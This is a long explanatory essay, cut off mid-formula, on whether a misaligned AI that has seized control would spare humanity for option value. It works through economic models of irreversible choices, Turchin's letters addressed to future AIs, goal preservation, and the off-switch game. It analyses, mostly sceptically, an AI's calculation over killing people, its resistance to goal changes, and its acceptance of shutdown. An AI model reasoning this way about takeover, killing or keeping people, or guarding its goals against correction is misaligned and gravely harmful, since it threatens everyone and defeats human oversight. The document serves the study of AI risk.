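# Option value as a reason for a misaligned AI to keep humans alive

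## What is the argument that an AI might spare humans in case it needs them later?

Option value is the extra worth of a choice that leaves other choices open while there is still more to learn. Economists apply the idea to decisions such as whether to flood a valley for a dam, since a government that waits can still flood the valley next year but cannot restore it after the flood. A few writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence have applied the same reasoning to an AI that has seized control of the world, has no fondness for people, and must decide what to do with several billion of them. It could kill everyone now or later, but it could not undo the killing. If it does not yet know everything it will come to want or need, it has some reason to wait.

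A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended, and a takeover is when misaligned AI seizes effectively all power on Earth. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* uses a stricter definition, which excludes cases where the AIs gained their power by trading with humans and largely kept their side of the deal. The exclusion is useful because an AI that still honours a deal with people has a reason to spare them that doesn't depend on what it might learn later.

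In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the standard account of why an AI could kill people without hating them. An AI with large projects wants energy. If it encloses the sun in a shell of collectors, the Earth freezes, and since plants and animals are also fuel, it may as well burn them too. It also has to consider that humans, having built one superintelligence, might build another. On this account, people survive only if the AI goes out of its way to keep them alive, which it won't do if it gains nothing from it.

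The option value argument is an attempt to name something it would get. In steps:

1. Killing all humans is irreversible. Afterwards the AI could not get them back at any price it would accept.
2. Sparing them is reversible. An AI that holds all power can kill them in a century about as easily as today.
3. The AI expects to learn a good deal more than it knows now, about the world and perhaps about its own goals.
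4. Something it learns might give it a use for living humans.
5. So sparing humans now has a value beyond whatever they are worth to the AI today, and killing them throws that value away.

The argument doesn't require the AI to think it will probably need people. Someone clearing out a house might keep a key that fits no lock they know of, even though it is probably useless, because it takes up little room and they couldn't get it back after throwing it away. Humanity takes up more room than a key and can make trouble, so the AI has to weigh these drawbacks against the chance that people will turn out to be useful. Economists have a formal model for weighing the two. If the drawbacks are large enough, an AI that accepts every step above should still kill everyone.

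The third step also requires the AI to think it might learn something that bears on the usefulness of humans. If it were already certain that no discovery could do so, even doubling its knowledge of physics every year would give it no reason to wait. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023), an open letter to a future AI, argues that an AI planning to turn planet-sized masses into computing power should expect to know far more afterwards than it does now. That makes a relevant surprise more plausible but doesn't show that there will be one.

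The argument assumes that killing humanity is irreversible, but its defenders acknowledge that a superintelligence could perhaps bring people back. They question whether killing and then resurrecting people would take fewer resources than leaving them alone. This claim is weaker than saying resurrection is impossible, but it is probably the right one to make, because an act is effectively irreversible if undoing it would take more resources than the AI is willing to use.

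### Three other reasons to spare people

Writers often mix this argument with other reasons an AI might have for leaving humans alive. The easiest way to tell the reasons apart is to ask what would make each one no longer apply.

An AI might need human labour now. Alexey Turchin, who works on global risks and life extension, argues in *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) that killing humans early would amount to suicide for the AI, because the power stations would stop and so would its computers. That seems right, but only until the AI has its own machines for generating power and making chips. Option value doesn't depend on any present use, so it can still be a reason to spare humans after that.

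An AI might care about people a little. Soares compares this to horses, which lost their economic role to the car but survive in some numbers because some humans enjoy having them around. A little concern left over from training might lead an AI to set aside one planet out of billions for humans. In the online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, humanity survives takeover in roughly this way, because the AI slightly endorses its welfare. This reason to spare humans would hold even if the AI were certain that they would never be useful to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares call such concern unlikely in *Resources for Chapter 5* of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, an argument that applies even to an AI with no concern for humans becomes more interesting.

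An AI might also spare humans because it has already made a deal with a distant civilisation that values human life, receiving stars in return for the humans' safety. Some writers extend this to acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other, each acting on its prediction of the other. An AI with such a deal spares people for as long as the deal holds. If the AI only suspects that someone might offer a deal one day, its reason for sparing them is option value.

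Redwood Research roughly guesses that, if an AI takes over, half of all living people die, and that outright extinction is about 25% likely. It expects everyone to die unless the AI cares a bit about humans or outsiders compensate it for sparing them. Redwood Research does not list option value as a separate reason for survival. A commenter on the notes suggests one version of it, that an AI might keep humans in anticipation of later trade with aliens, and gives this and trade based only on predicting aliens a joint probability of 5 to 10%. Another commenter, on Soares's essay, similarly objects that an account of AIs that don't care about humans should still cover what humans might be worth for trade and science.

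### How the argument took shape

Writers claimed that machines would need people long before anyone claimed that they only might. In 1863, Samuel Butler argued that machines would depend on humans to help them reproduce. The novelist Vernor Vinge came closer to option value when he suggested that machines would do well to keep people as a backup, because humans would eventually rebuild advanced machines if every machine failed. The machines might never need this backup, but if they did, they would be worse off for having given it up.

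The argument spread through messages written directly to AIs, a practice that began separately. Turchin traces the practice to 2007, when J. Storrs Hall opened a book with a letter urging future AIs to keep their consciences. That same year, Rolf Nelson publicly promised that if humanity ever built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate hostile AIs and switch off any that destroyed humanity, so that no hostile AI could be sure it was not in such a simulation. Neither Hall nor Nelson relied on the AI's uncertainty about what it would need later.

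Turchin entered a 2017 version of *Message to Any Future AI* for an AI alignment prize. By 2021 the text had grown to around forty arguments, including the claim that sparing and killing humans are not symmetrical choices. He needed that claim because most of his arguments resemble Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for believing in God on the ground that even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite loss. The usual objection to such arguments is that for every far-fetched reason to spare humans, someone can invent a far-fetched reason to kill them, such as a slight chance that they will rebel.

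Turchin replies that an AI that spares humans can still kill them later if it finds a reason to, but once it has killed them, it is too late to act on a reason to spare them. By his rough count, killing humanity eliminates half of the AI's possible futures.

The "half" shouldn't be given any weight, because an option's value depends on how much the AI might gain from using it, and possible futures containing humans add nothing if the AI would never choose any of them. The sounder part of the claim is that an AI unsure what to do can spare humans now and kill them later, but can't undo killing them. But if humans might build a rival superintelligence next year, an AI that spares them may lose its chance to prevent it. Turchin answers that the AI could make this risk as low as it likes, which is more believable if the AI has already taken over than if it is still fighting.

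He also remarks that sparing humanity involves no action at all. This is hard to square with Soares's picture, in which the AI's ordinary industry freezes the planet unless the AI takes steps to prevent that. Those steps slow it down, and Soares points out that a faster start lets an AI reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. So sparing people also permanently removes some options. These may be a very small share of the total, but the asymmetry between sparing people and killing them is then a matter of degree, and the argument has to account for the size of the loss.

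Turchin has a thriftier version that I would expect to travel better.

Working out whether humans are useful takes computing power, and an AI has little to spare early on. It can leave people alive and settle the question later, when it has a galaxy's worth of computers. Under this argument, the AI should postpone every irreversible act until it has either finished improving itself or built a complete model of the universe.

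Turchin wrote these arguments for an AI to read, and his text is openly advocacy as well as analysis. He grants that many of the arguments are weak but includes them in the hope that at least one will work. Near the end, he tells the AI that at least one of several statements is true, including that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation it lives in. He puts the chance that such a message would make a dangerous AI safer at around 1%. Readers should therefore judge each argument separately and give no weight to how many there are. The asymmetry claim holds up better than most of the others because it doesn't depend on aliens or simulators existing.

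Miller and colleagues, who credit Turchin in their notes, open their letter with this argument. The best reply came from a commenter who answered in the voice of an AI that wants only to fill the universe with squiggles. This AI agrees that humans might turn out to help and says it will probably keep them "in some form" while it is unsure, since keeping them takes few resources. But working out its strategy is its top priority, and it expects to finish. After that, only a concrete use for humans would save them. This time limit matches Turchin's own advice to wait until the AI's model of the universe is complete.

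In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, also part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans are useful for many things but are not the best solution to most of them, and that people who think otherwise tend to start from a pleasant outcome and work backwards to a motive. This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI will want human workers. It is a weaker objection to option value, which concerns needs that the AI has not yet discovered. But if an AI can design something better than a human for nearly any task, the only needs left are those that call for humans in particular, perhaps because of where they came from or what only they can reveal.

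### What the AI could still do to people

An AI that follows the argument would keep whatever it might need later, which might not be much. One rebuttal to Miller and colleagues, with the same main title, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, grants that some of their reasons for keeping humans are valid but denies that they call for anywhere near the present population. Turchin notes that a small group would need only a single space base, and that records of humanity would fit in a few milligrams of matter. If the AI must kill people, he asks it to freeze or scan their brains first. Each of these measures would preserve some of the AI's option to use humans later, even though most people died.

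The argument also gives no reason to expect that humans would remain free. An AI that wants humans available for a later purpose has no reason to let them govern themselves, and some reason to stop them from building anything that could challenge it. Redwood Research points out that even an AI with a slight wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. Whether the survivors lived well would depend on whether the AI's possible future use for them required it. A commenter on the letter by Miller and colleagues worried that persuading an AI to keep humans for such reasons might replace the risk of extinction with a risk of lasting suffering, since those reasons don't require the AI to give them lives worth living.

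## How is the value of putting off an irreversible choice calculated?

Two papers from 1974 showed how to calculate the value of waiting before making an irreversible choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows what it would be worth untouched. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, had in mind a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. All three objected to planners who don't know what a forest will be worth in thirty years, so they average the possible values and treat that average as certain. Henry proved that such planners make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk, because they ignore that they will know more in thirty years and can act on it only if the forest is still there.

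The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that can be kept or converted to farmland, either now or later. The planner knows what the crops would bring in but not what the forest is worth, which might be a lot if it contains useful genetic material. If the planner waits and the forest proves valuable, keeping it brings in 320 in total, while converting it late brings in 140. If it proves to be worth little, keeping it brings in 60, while converting it late still brings in 140. A planner who waits can therefore choose the better option in each case and end up with either 320 or 140. On the chapter's probabilities that averages 232, which is more than the planner would expect from converting the forest now or committing to preserve it forever. Without the option to wait, converting now would look best.

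Quasi-option value, Arrow and Fisher's term, is the gain that the prospect of learning gives someone who has already put off the irreversible act. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, show that it can't be negative. A planner who chooses after finding out what the forest is worth does at least as well, on average, as one who must choose before, because the better-informed planner could ignore the information. In symbols, E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B]), where A and B are the uncertain payoffs of the two choices and E is the average over all possible outcomes.

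Quasi-option value is positive only if the payoffs are uncertain, the act is irreversible, and the planner expects to learn something before the next decision.

### The calculation for an AI

Traeger (2013) splits the value of waiting into two parts in *What's the Option?*. His model has two periods and one irreversible project, which the decision maker can carry out in the first period, in the second, or never. For an AI that has taken over, the project would be killing all humans.

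Suppose the first period is a century and the second is the next thousand years. Upkeep is everything the AI gives up in resources, delay and guarding while it keeps humans alive. It is 1 in the first period and 10 in the second. There is a one in ten chance that the AI will turn out to need living humans for something worth 40 to it, and it will find out at the end of the first century. The AI measures every plan against killing everyone now, which counts as 0. The numbers are invented, and the units are whatever the AI cares about.

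| Plan | If the need turns up (chance 0.1) | If it doesn't (chance 0.9) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never kill | 29 | −11 | −7 |
| Spare now, decide later without learning anything | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Spare now, decide later after learning | 29 | −1 | 2 |

The 29 is the AI's gain of 40 minus 11 in upkeep. The third plan comes to −1 in both cases because an AI that has learned nothing by the end of the century will kill everyone then. Keeping humans any longer would bring it an average gain of 4 but require 10 in upkeep. The −1 is the first century's upkeep, which brought no gain.

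Traeger's three quantities are differences between rows of this table:

- The net present value of killing now is its worth minus the worth of never killing: 0 − (−7) = 7.
- Simple option value is the worth of waiting without learning minus the worth of never killing: −1 − (−7) = 6.
- Quasi-option value is the worth of waiting with learning minus the worth of waiting without it: 2 − (−1) = 3.

His rule is to act now only if the net present value is greater than the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. Here the net present value is 7 and the sum is 9, so the AI should wait. If the AI expected to learn nothing, only the simple option value of 6 would count in favor of waiting, so under this rule it should kill everyone at once.

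Simple option value makes up two thirds of the total and doesn't depend on humans being useful. It is the loss the AI avoids by being able to kill people later instead of having to keep them alive forever. If the AI could only choose between killing everyone today and sparing them forever, it would kill them, because that option is worth 7 more to it. The AI in this example therefore spares people for a century partly because it isn't committed to sparing them for longer.

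The value of never killing appears on both sides of Traeger's rule and cancels out, leaving a comparison between waiting with learning, worth 2, and killing now, worth 0. An AI that plans ahead competently would make that comparison directly and never need to calculate a quasi-option value. The OECD chapter quotes a textbook by Myrick Freeman and colleagues that makes the same point about governments. It describes quasi-option value as the benefit of using a better decision procedure, so planners who already use one have no reason to calculate it. They shouldn't add it to the value of a forest as though the forest provided it. Likewise, an AI that has already allowed for everything it might use humans for, and for its freedom to decide later, can't count option value as a further reason to spare them.

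With a chance *p* that the need turns up, waiting is worth 30*p* − 1. The 30 is the 40 the AI would gain, less the second period's upkeep. The result is positive if *p* is more than 1 in 30. More generally, the AI should wait if

*p* × (worth of the need − second-period upkeep) > first-period upkeep.

First-period upkeep weighs more in the calculation than second-period upkeep because the AI must provide the first for certain and the second only if it has found a use for people. In the example, the AI would become indifferent between waiting and killing if first-period upkeep rose by 2 or if second-period upkeep rose by 20. The upkeep required until the AI has found out what it wants to know therefore matters most for people living at the time of a takeover. If the AI could put off the decision again at the end of the century, it would have to repeat the calculation with whatever it still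 expected to learn.

By the same formula, a remote chance of needing humans justifies very little upkeep by itself. If the need is worth 40 and its probability is one in a million, waiting makes sense only if first-period upkeep is below 0.00003. Someone who argues that even a tiny chance of needing humans is enough to justify waiting is also assuming that upkeep is tiny or that the need would be worth an enormous amount.

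Quasi-option value can be positive without changing which choice is better. If the chance of needing humans were one in fifty, the quasi-option value of sparing them would be 0.6, but waiting would be worth −0.4, so the AI would do better to kill everyone now. Since quasi-option value can never be below zero, showing that it is positive does little to show that the AI should spare humans.

Impatience can also make it better to act now, even when waiting would bring useful information. Traeger gives the example of a project that costs 1 now and is equally likely to return 4 or nothing. Going ahead today is worth 1 on average. A decision maker that waits will learn the return first and go ahead only in the good case, which is worth 1.5 on average but comes a period later. A decision maker that counts next period's gains at less than two thirds of today's should therefore go ahead now.

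This calculation doesn't assume that the AI dislikes risk. Every figure in the table is a probability-weighted average, so the AI values an even chance of 2 or nothing the same as a certain 1. Environmental economists also have an older quantity called option value, which does depend on people's dislike of risk and can be negative. Most writing on AI doesn't separate the two. The objection that a superintelligence would have no reason to be timid applies only to the older quantity.

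### What happens when a condition fails

If the AI were certain that it would never need humans, waiting would be worth −1 and it would kill them. If it were certain that it would need them, it would spare them without having to find anything out, and quasi-option value would be zero. Between these extremes, quasi-option value in the example rises to a peak of 7.5, when the chance of needing humans is one in four, and then falls. The peak is there because information is worth most when the AI would be undecided without it. At one in four, an AI without more information would be indifferent between keeping people for the second period and killing them, because the average gain of 40 × ¼ equals the upkeep of 10.

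The prospect of finding evidence gives the AI a reason to wait only if that evidence could move its estimate past that threshold. Suppose the AI starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that it will need humans, and the strongest evidence it could find in the first century would raise this to 20%. The average gain from keeping them would then be 8, which is still less than the upkeep of 10, so the AI would kill people whether or not it found the evidence.

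The value of waiting also depends on the chance of learning anything. Suppose the AI will either find out for certain by the end of the century or learn nothing. If the chance of finding out is *q*, waiting is worth 3*q* − 1, so the AI should wait only if *q* is more than one in three. The OECD chapter notes that delay gains nothing if ignorance can't be resolved. For example, an AI might be uncertain about whether it is inside a simulation and expect to be just as uncertain in a million years. That uncertainty may affect what it does for other reasons, but it doesn't add to the value of waiting.

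Irreversibility comes in degrees. The OECD chapter observes that a forest can grow back after farming, with different ecological features, and that people may one day be able to recreate extinct species. Suppose the AI could kill everyone now and bring humans back in the second period for 15, upkeep included. It would bring them back only if it needed them, so killing now would be worth 0.1 × (40 − 15) = 2.5. Waiting is worth 2, so the AI would do better by killing them. It would do better by sparing them only if bringing them back took more than 20.

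Fisher and Hanemann also assume that what the planner learns does not depend on developing the land, and they call this assumption very important. They think it is reasonable for wild species, because people find out whether a plant is useful by studying it, not by developing its habitat. It is less obviously true for an AI. If the fastest way to build the computers that Turchin wants the AI to wait for begins with taking the Earth apart, sparing humans slows the learning that is meant to justify sparing them. The AI would have to subtract the loss from that delay from the benefit of waiting, or count it as part of upkeep.

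The 1974 result also concerns all-or-nothing choices. In these, the prospect of learning more can lead a decision maker to wait instead of acting now, but never to act now instead of waiting. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value must be revised when a planner can develop part of the land. Later economists disagreed about how much of the result still holds. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, describe a difficult case from Larry Epstein, in which a firm buys machinery before it knows what its product will sell for and hires workers afterwards. With some production methods, the firm will buy more machinery if it expects to learn the price than if it doesn't. Narain and colleagues argue that the tendency to hold back exists even in this case if flexibility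 is defined properly, and that the genuine exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

The theorem covers only an AI that must choose between sparing everyone and sparing no one. An AI could spare any number of people, so the theorem doesn't show that an AI will spare more people the more it expects to learn.

### An option to invest

Economists reached a similar idea by studying investment. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book is about firms that have to decide when to build something they can't sell again. Fisher's version of their example is a factory that will make one widget per period forever. The firm knows today's price, and next period the price will move up or down and stay there. The textbook rule is to build the factory if its average return is more than it costs. But a firm that waits one period can see which way the price went and build only if the factory will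 be profitable.

Dixit and Pindyck compare the chance to build a factory to a call option, the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. Building the factory uses up the option, so they argue that a firm should count the lost option as part of the cost of building.

The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the value of a decision maker's best plan when it can act now or later, minus the value of its best plan when it must act now or never. In the example, the AI's best plan is worth 2 when it is free to wait. When it must act now or never, its best plan is to kill everyone, which is worth 0. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is therefore 2, while the quasi-option value is 3.

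Traeger, building on a correction by Mensink and Requate, showed that the two measures usually differ, although Fisher had argued in 1997 that they were the same. The gap of 1 in the example is the upkeep for the first century. Quasi-option value counts only what the AI gains from learning once it has decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure also subtracts what the AI loses by waiting. The two are equal when delay itself brings no gain or loss.

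The Dixit-Pindyck measure is easier to use for decisions. If it is greater than zero, the AI should wait. If it is zero, the AI can use the ordinary comparison between killing now and never killing. The claim that option value would protect humans usually requires the Dixit-Pindyck measure to be positive, after subtracting what the AI loses by waiting. The argument that an AI can always kill later shows only that quasi-option value isn't negative.

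### How large the value has proved in practice

The OECD chapter says that estimates of quasi-option value for real places are hard to find, although the literature on investment suggests that the value of waiting can be large compared with the sums at stake.

The closest parallel to keeping humans in case they turn out to be useful is probably Fisher and Hanemann's example of a wild relative of corn, found in a remote mountain range in Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, it grows back every year, and it resists several major diseases. Fisher and Hanemann imagine a planner who doesn't yet know about the plant and must decide whether to develop the land. They assume a 25% chance that preserving the land will lead to any benefit. The expected future benefits are $3.1 billion from development and less than $0.8 billion from preservation. Even so, the option value is $0.33 billion, so the planner should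 develop the land now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by at least that much. A planner who ignored the chance of learning would develop it for any immediate gain.

The paper calls the example partly hypothetical and admits to cheating a little, because people had already found the plant by the time the paper was written. This matters for any argument from the example to a misaligned AI, since it is easy to find cases where a neglected species turned out to matter and much harder to count all the species that didn't.

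Albers, Fisher and Hanemann (1995), in *Valuation and Management of Tropical Forests*, applied the method to Khao Yai National Park in Thailand. They divided the park into four plots and compared two hypothetical managers, one who used averages and one who allowed for future information. Each manager could preserve a plot, farm it lightly, or turn it over permanently to crops and eucalyptus. Much of the uncertainty was about how valuable the park's elephants would be and whether tourists would stop coming. Option value came to only 1.6% of what the park was worth to the manager who allowed for new information. But the managers made the same choice on three plots and opposite choices on the fourth, an area of about 1,000 square kilometres in the middle of the park. The manager who used averages cleared it, losing about half the parkland.

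A small option value can determine the choice when the alternatives are nearly equal. When Albers and colleagues raised both managers' discount rate from 10% to 20% a year, option value fell to zero and both cleared the whole park. With no discounting, option value was 1.8%, but both managers preserved the same land. Albers and colleagues describe their data as rough and the exercise as an illustration.

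They attribute the low figure to discounting, which made the later periods count for little, and to possible outcomes that weren't very far apart. They expect larger values where uncertainty concerns the near future or where the outcomes differ greatly, as with the possible role of tropical forests in the global climate. An AI deciding about humanity might meet the second condition, since humans could turn out to be anything from useless to irreplaceable. But this raises the value of waiting only if the AI gives a non-negligible probability to humans being very valuable to it.

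Surveys have produced much higher figures. The OECD chapter reports a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. It compared what they would pay for cleaner water now with what they would pay if they could first spend a year learning about the benefits. The loss of that chance to learn was equivalent to more than 75% of what they would pay on average. The survey measures how people feel about committing early, and its sample is small, so it is weak evidence of how much a planner would gain by waiting a year, and even weaker evidence about an AI.

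Bulte, van Soest and colleagues (2002), in *Forest Conservation in Costa Rica*, asked how much rainforest the country should keep when the benefits of keeping it are uncertain but rising. They found that uncertainty substantially affected the case for conservation, but less than how fast the benefits were rising and whether other countries paid Costa Rica for its forests. They concluded that, without such payments, further deforestation might be justified.

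This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that option value alone would save humanity. The forests of Costa Rica meet all three conditions and had real option value, but not enough to make up for an otherwise weak case for preserving them. The AI's calculation likewise depends mostly on ordinary factors: how likely it is to need humans, how much it would gain from them, and how many resources it would use to keep them alive before finding out whether it needs them.

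## Can an AI be unsure what it will want later?

An AI might come to want humans because it learned something about the world or came to understand its own goals differently. It might also be replaced by a new AI whose different goals lead it to want humans. People who say that an AI "may need us later" often don't distinguish these cases, but an AI has a clear reason to prepare for its own future needs and a much weaker one to prepare for those of its replacement.

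In the simple case, an AI is unsure what it will want later because it is unsure about facts. An AI that will only ever want to make as many paperclips as possible still doesn't know what it will want to own in a thousand years, just as someone who only cares about staying dry doesn't know whether they will want an umbrella tomorrow. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from subgoals, which an intelligent agent will routinely revise as it learns. Keeping humans could become a subgoal for the paperclip maker, so preserving them now has option value. The AI has no conflict with its later self over the upkeep, because both want paperclips. The earlier example, in which an AI had a one in ten chance of needing humans, applies unchanged.

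An AI can also be unsure about its final goals. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Stephen Omohundro describes a chess machine that is also supposed to play checkers. Before it acts, it has to decide how much each game matters, so he expects self-improving systems to want to clarify their goals. An AI that came out of training with hundreds of half-formed wants would have much more to clarify. Some of those wants might involve people, and the AI might not know how much weight to give those wants until it had thought for a long time.

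Whether this creates option value depends on how the AI regards its later conclusions. Someone who takes a year off to work out what they want from life usually treats the answer as a discovery about themselves. An AI with that attitude has the same reason to wait as the paperclip maker does. Another AI might regard any change in its final goals as damage.

The earlier numbers show how much this matters. Let *w* be the weight that the AI gives to whatever its later self will want, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as its present wants). With the same one in ten chance of a want worth 40, and upkeep of 1 and then 10, waiting is worth this much to the present AI:

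0.1 × (40*w* − 10) − 1.

The upkeep isn't multiplied by *w*, because it uses resources that the AI could spend on its present goals. If *w* is 1, waiting is worth 2, as before. If *w* is one half, the AI is indifferent. If *w* is 0, waiting is worth −2, because the AI provides a century of upkeep and then risks its later self spending more on people. An AI that gives no weight to its later wants therefore has a further reason to kill humans first if it expects to grow fond of them and can't prevent the change.

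### When the AI's picture of the world changes

An AI's goals may also stop making sense as it learns. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) notes that an agent's goal may refer to things in its ontology, the objects and states in its model of the world. If the agent replaces the model, the goal may no longer refer to anything. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it has to decide what its goal now means before it can plan anything.

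De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the agent's old model to its new one. The agent looks for a function φ that matches each state in the new model with the states it most resembles in the old one, then values the new state by applying the old goal to those matches. To find φ, the agent also needs a second function that maps old states to new ones. It adjusts both functions until each model's predictions about actions and sensations, once translated, agree with the other's.

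De Blanc tried this method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A simple search program matched the two ends of the new corridor almost perfectly with the two ends of the old one, and split the new middle position about evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models, so it offers little guidance about how an AI's goals would survive a revolution in physics.

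An AI that expects such a crisis has some reason to delay irreversible acts, since it doesn't yet know what will count as a loss under its goal. But this is a reason to keep humans alive only if some plausible translation of the goal involves them. Suppose that training left an AI wanting its users to be satisfied. It may not know whether a simulated user counts, or a machine that it built to be satisfied with everything. If it kills all humans and later concludes that only living ones counted, it has destroyed the only things its goal was about. The paperclip maker may have trouble deciding what counts as a paperclip in the new physics, but it is unlikely to decide that humans do, especially if translation tends to preserve as much of the old goal as it did in the corridor.

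De Blanc notes that an agent whose goal concerns only its own inputs, such as a reward signal, keeps the same inputs whatever it believes about physics. Such an agent would have no ontological crisis to wait for. De Blanc dislikes this design because the agent may tamper with the signal.

A crisis could also go badly for people. John Clark Levin, who expects an AI takeover to kill more people than Redwood Research expects, imagines an AI that runs a high-energy physics experiment and is so shaken by the result that it kills everyone, even at great sacrifice and risk to itself. He takes this seriously because current AIs that defy humans have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or knowingly malicious persona, rather than calculated that defiance would benefit them.

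Current models may be a poor guide to an AI that could seize the world. Still, Levin's scenario complicates the option value argument, which depends on the AI learning things that change its mind. That learning could also change the AI in ways that harm the people it has spared.

### Would an AI care what its successor wants?

A successor is a later version of the AI, or a new AI that it builds, whose goals may differ from its own. What a successor might want is the hardest kind of future want to turn into a reason for sparing humans. Omohundro and Bostrom both argue that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and thinks that it may matter more than survival for software, since a program can move to another machine or copy itself. An AI that reasons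 this way would try to avoid having a successor with different goals. It has no obvious reason to keep humans alive for that successor's use, so its *w* in the formula above is 0.

Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it pursues the old goal until the change and no longer has that goal afterwards. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic adapts its example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up a necessary means of getting one.

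The critic seems to be right about any agent that judges the future by what it wants now, which is the kind of agent that matters here. Rhys Southan, a coauthor of the paper, says in the discussion that preserving a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that he isn't predicting that AIs will change their goals. He claims only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational. Even if he is right, the fact that an AI may rationally drop its goal doesn't give it a reason to prepare for the next one.

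Another contributor to the discussion distinguishes two formulas for what an AI might maximise. Under the first, the AI adds up the value of all future moments, judged by its current goals. It therefore resists changes to those goals and gives no weight to what its successor will want. Under the second, the AI judges each moment by the goals it will have at that moment, so its later wants count in full. The contributor points out that this second AI would like to modify itself at once to have goals that are very easy to achieve. Such goals are unlikely to include looking after eight billion people. Neither formula gives an AI much reason to spare humans for its successor's sake.

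There are exceptions, because an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion, according to Bostrom. His human example is someone who decides to have a child, predicting that they will come to love it for its own sake although they don't particularly care about children now. An AI with such a goal would accept its later reflection as authoritative, so a want that emerged from the right kind of reflection would get a *w* close to 1. The AI would probably set conditions. It might trust and prepare for conclusions it reached by careful thought, but not ones that came from a copying error.

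An AI might also expect to share power with its successor. Turchin thinks this could be hard to avoid, because an AI that redesigns itself has the same problem its makers had with it and may produce a version it can't control. If the two have to negotiate, the present AI could benefit from owning something the successor wants. Turchin suggests elsewhere that rival AIs could merge into one whose goals combine theirs in proportion to the resources each contributes. In such a merger, the successor's goals would count in proportion to its power.

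The successor doesn't exist yet, so it can't promise anything. An AI that spared humans for the successor's sake would need a reason to believe that the successor would reward this afterwards. Bostrom notes that agents can make their promises credible by adopting a final goal of honouring past commitments and letting others verify that they have it. But an AI that could build that goal into its successor could probably build in its other goals as well, and then it wouldn't need to prepare for a successor that wants different things.

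### Turchin's advice to wait

Turchin wants the AI to put off its decision about humans until it has finished improving itself, because its opinion of their usefulness will probably change as it learns. This is sound advice for an AI with fixed goals, but only while it might still learn something that could change that decision. It might settle every question about humans long before self-improvement ends and spend the remaining time on unrelated subjects such as astronomy.

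The advice to wait is weaker if self-improvement changes the AI's goals, because the AI would then be waiting for the benefit of a successor whose preferences it might not care about. Turchin warns the AI against radical self-improvement and tells it not to change its world model, or its main goals will lose their meaning. This warning is hard to combine with the advice to wait. An AI that never changes its world model can learn much less about whether it needs people, but changing the model risks the goals it would need people for.

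He also argues that an AI may be working from the wrong goals, and that if it kills its creators, who know the correct version, it will never know its actual goal. He concludes that the AI should preserve its creators forever, work on extending their lives, and avoid altering their minds, which might damage their knowledge of the goal. If its goal seems to have no limit, it should check whether they meant it to have one, since they may have wanted only a single paperclip.

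Most misaligned AIs would have no use for this information. An AI that wants paperclips may already know that its makers wanted something else. Learning exactly what they wanted would not change its goal, just as people don't want more children when they learn that evolution "meant" them to have as many as possible. Turchin's argument applies to an AI whose final goal is to do what its makers intended, but which has misunderstood them. That is a narrower kind of misalignment, and researchers have studied a formal version of it.

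### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues ask when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human, *U*, might be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off.

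Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −1. If the robot acts at once, the action is worth 0.5 on average. If it waits, a human who knows her own interests will allow the action in the good case and stop it in the bad one, so waiting is worth 1 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They note that the same reasoning is behind the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The same inequality is also behind quasi-option value, where the information comes from next century's discoveries instead of the human's decision.

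The result depends on the human being informative. If the human in the example decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 0.25 and the robot should act at once. If she chooses correctly with probability *c*, waiting is worth 1.5*c* − 0.5, so the robot should wait only if she is right more than two thirds of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has little idea.

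They derive a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait is

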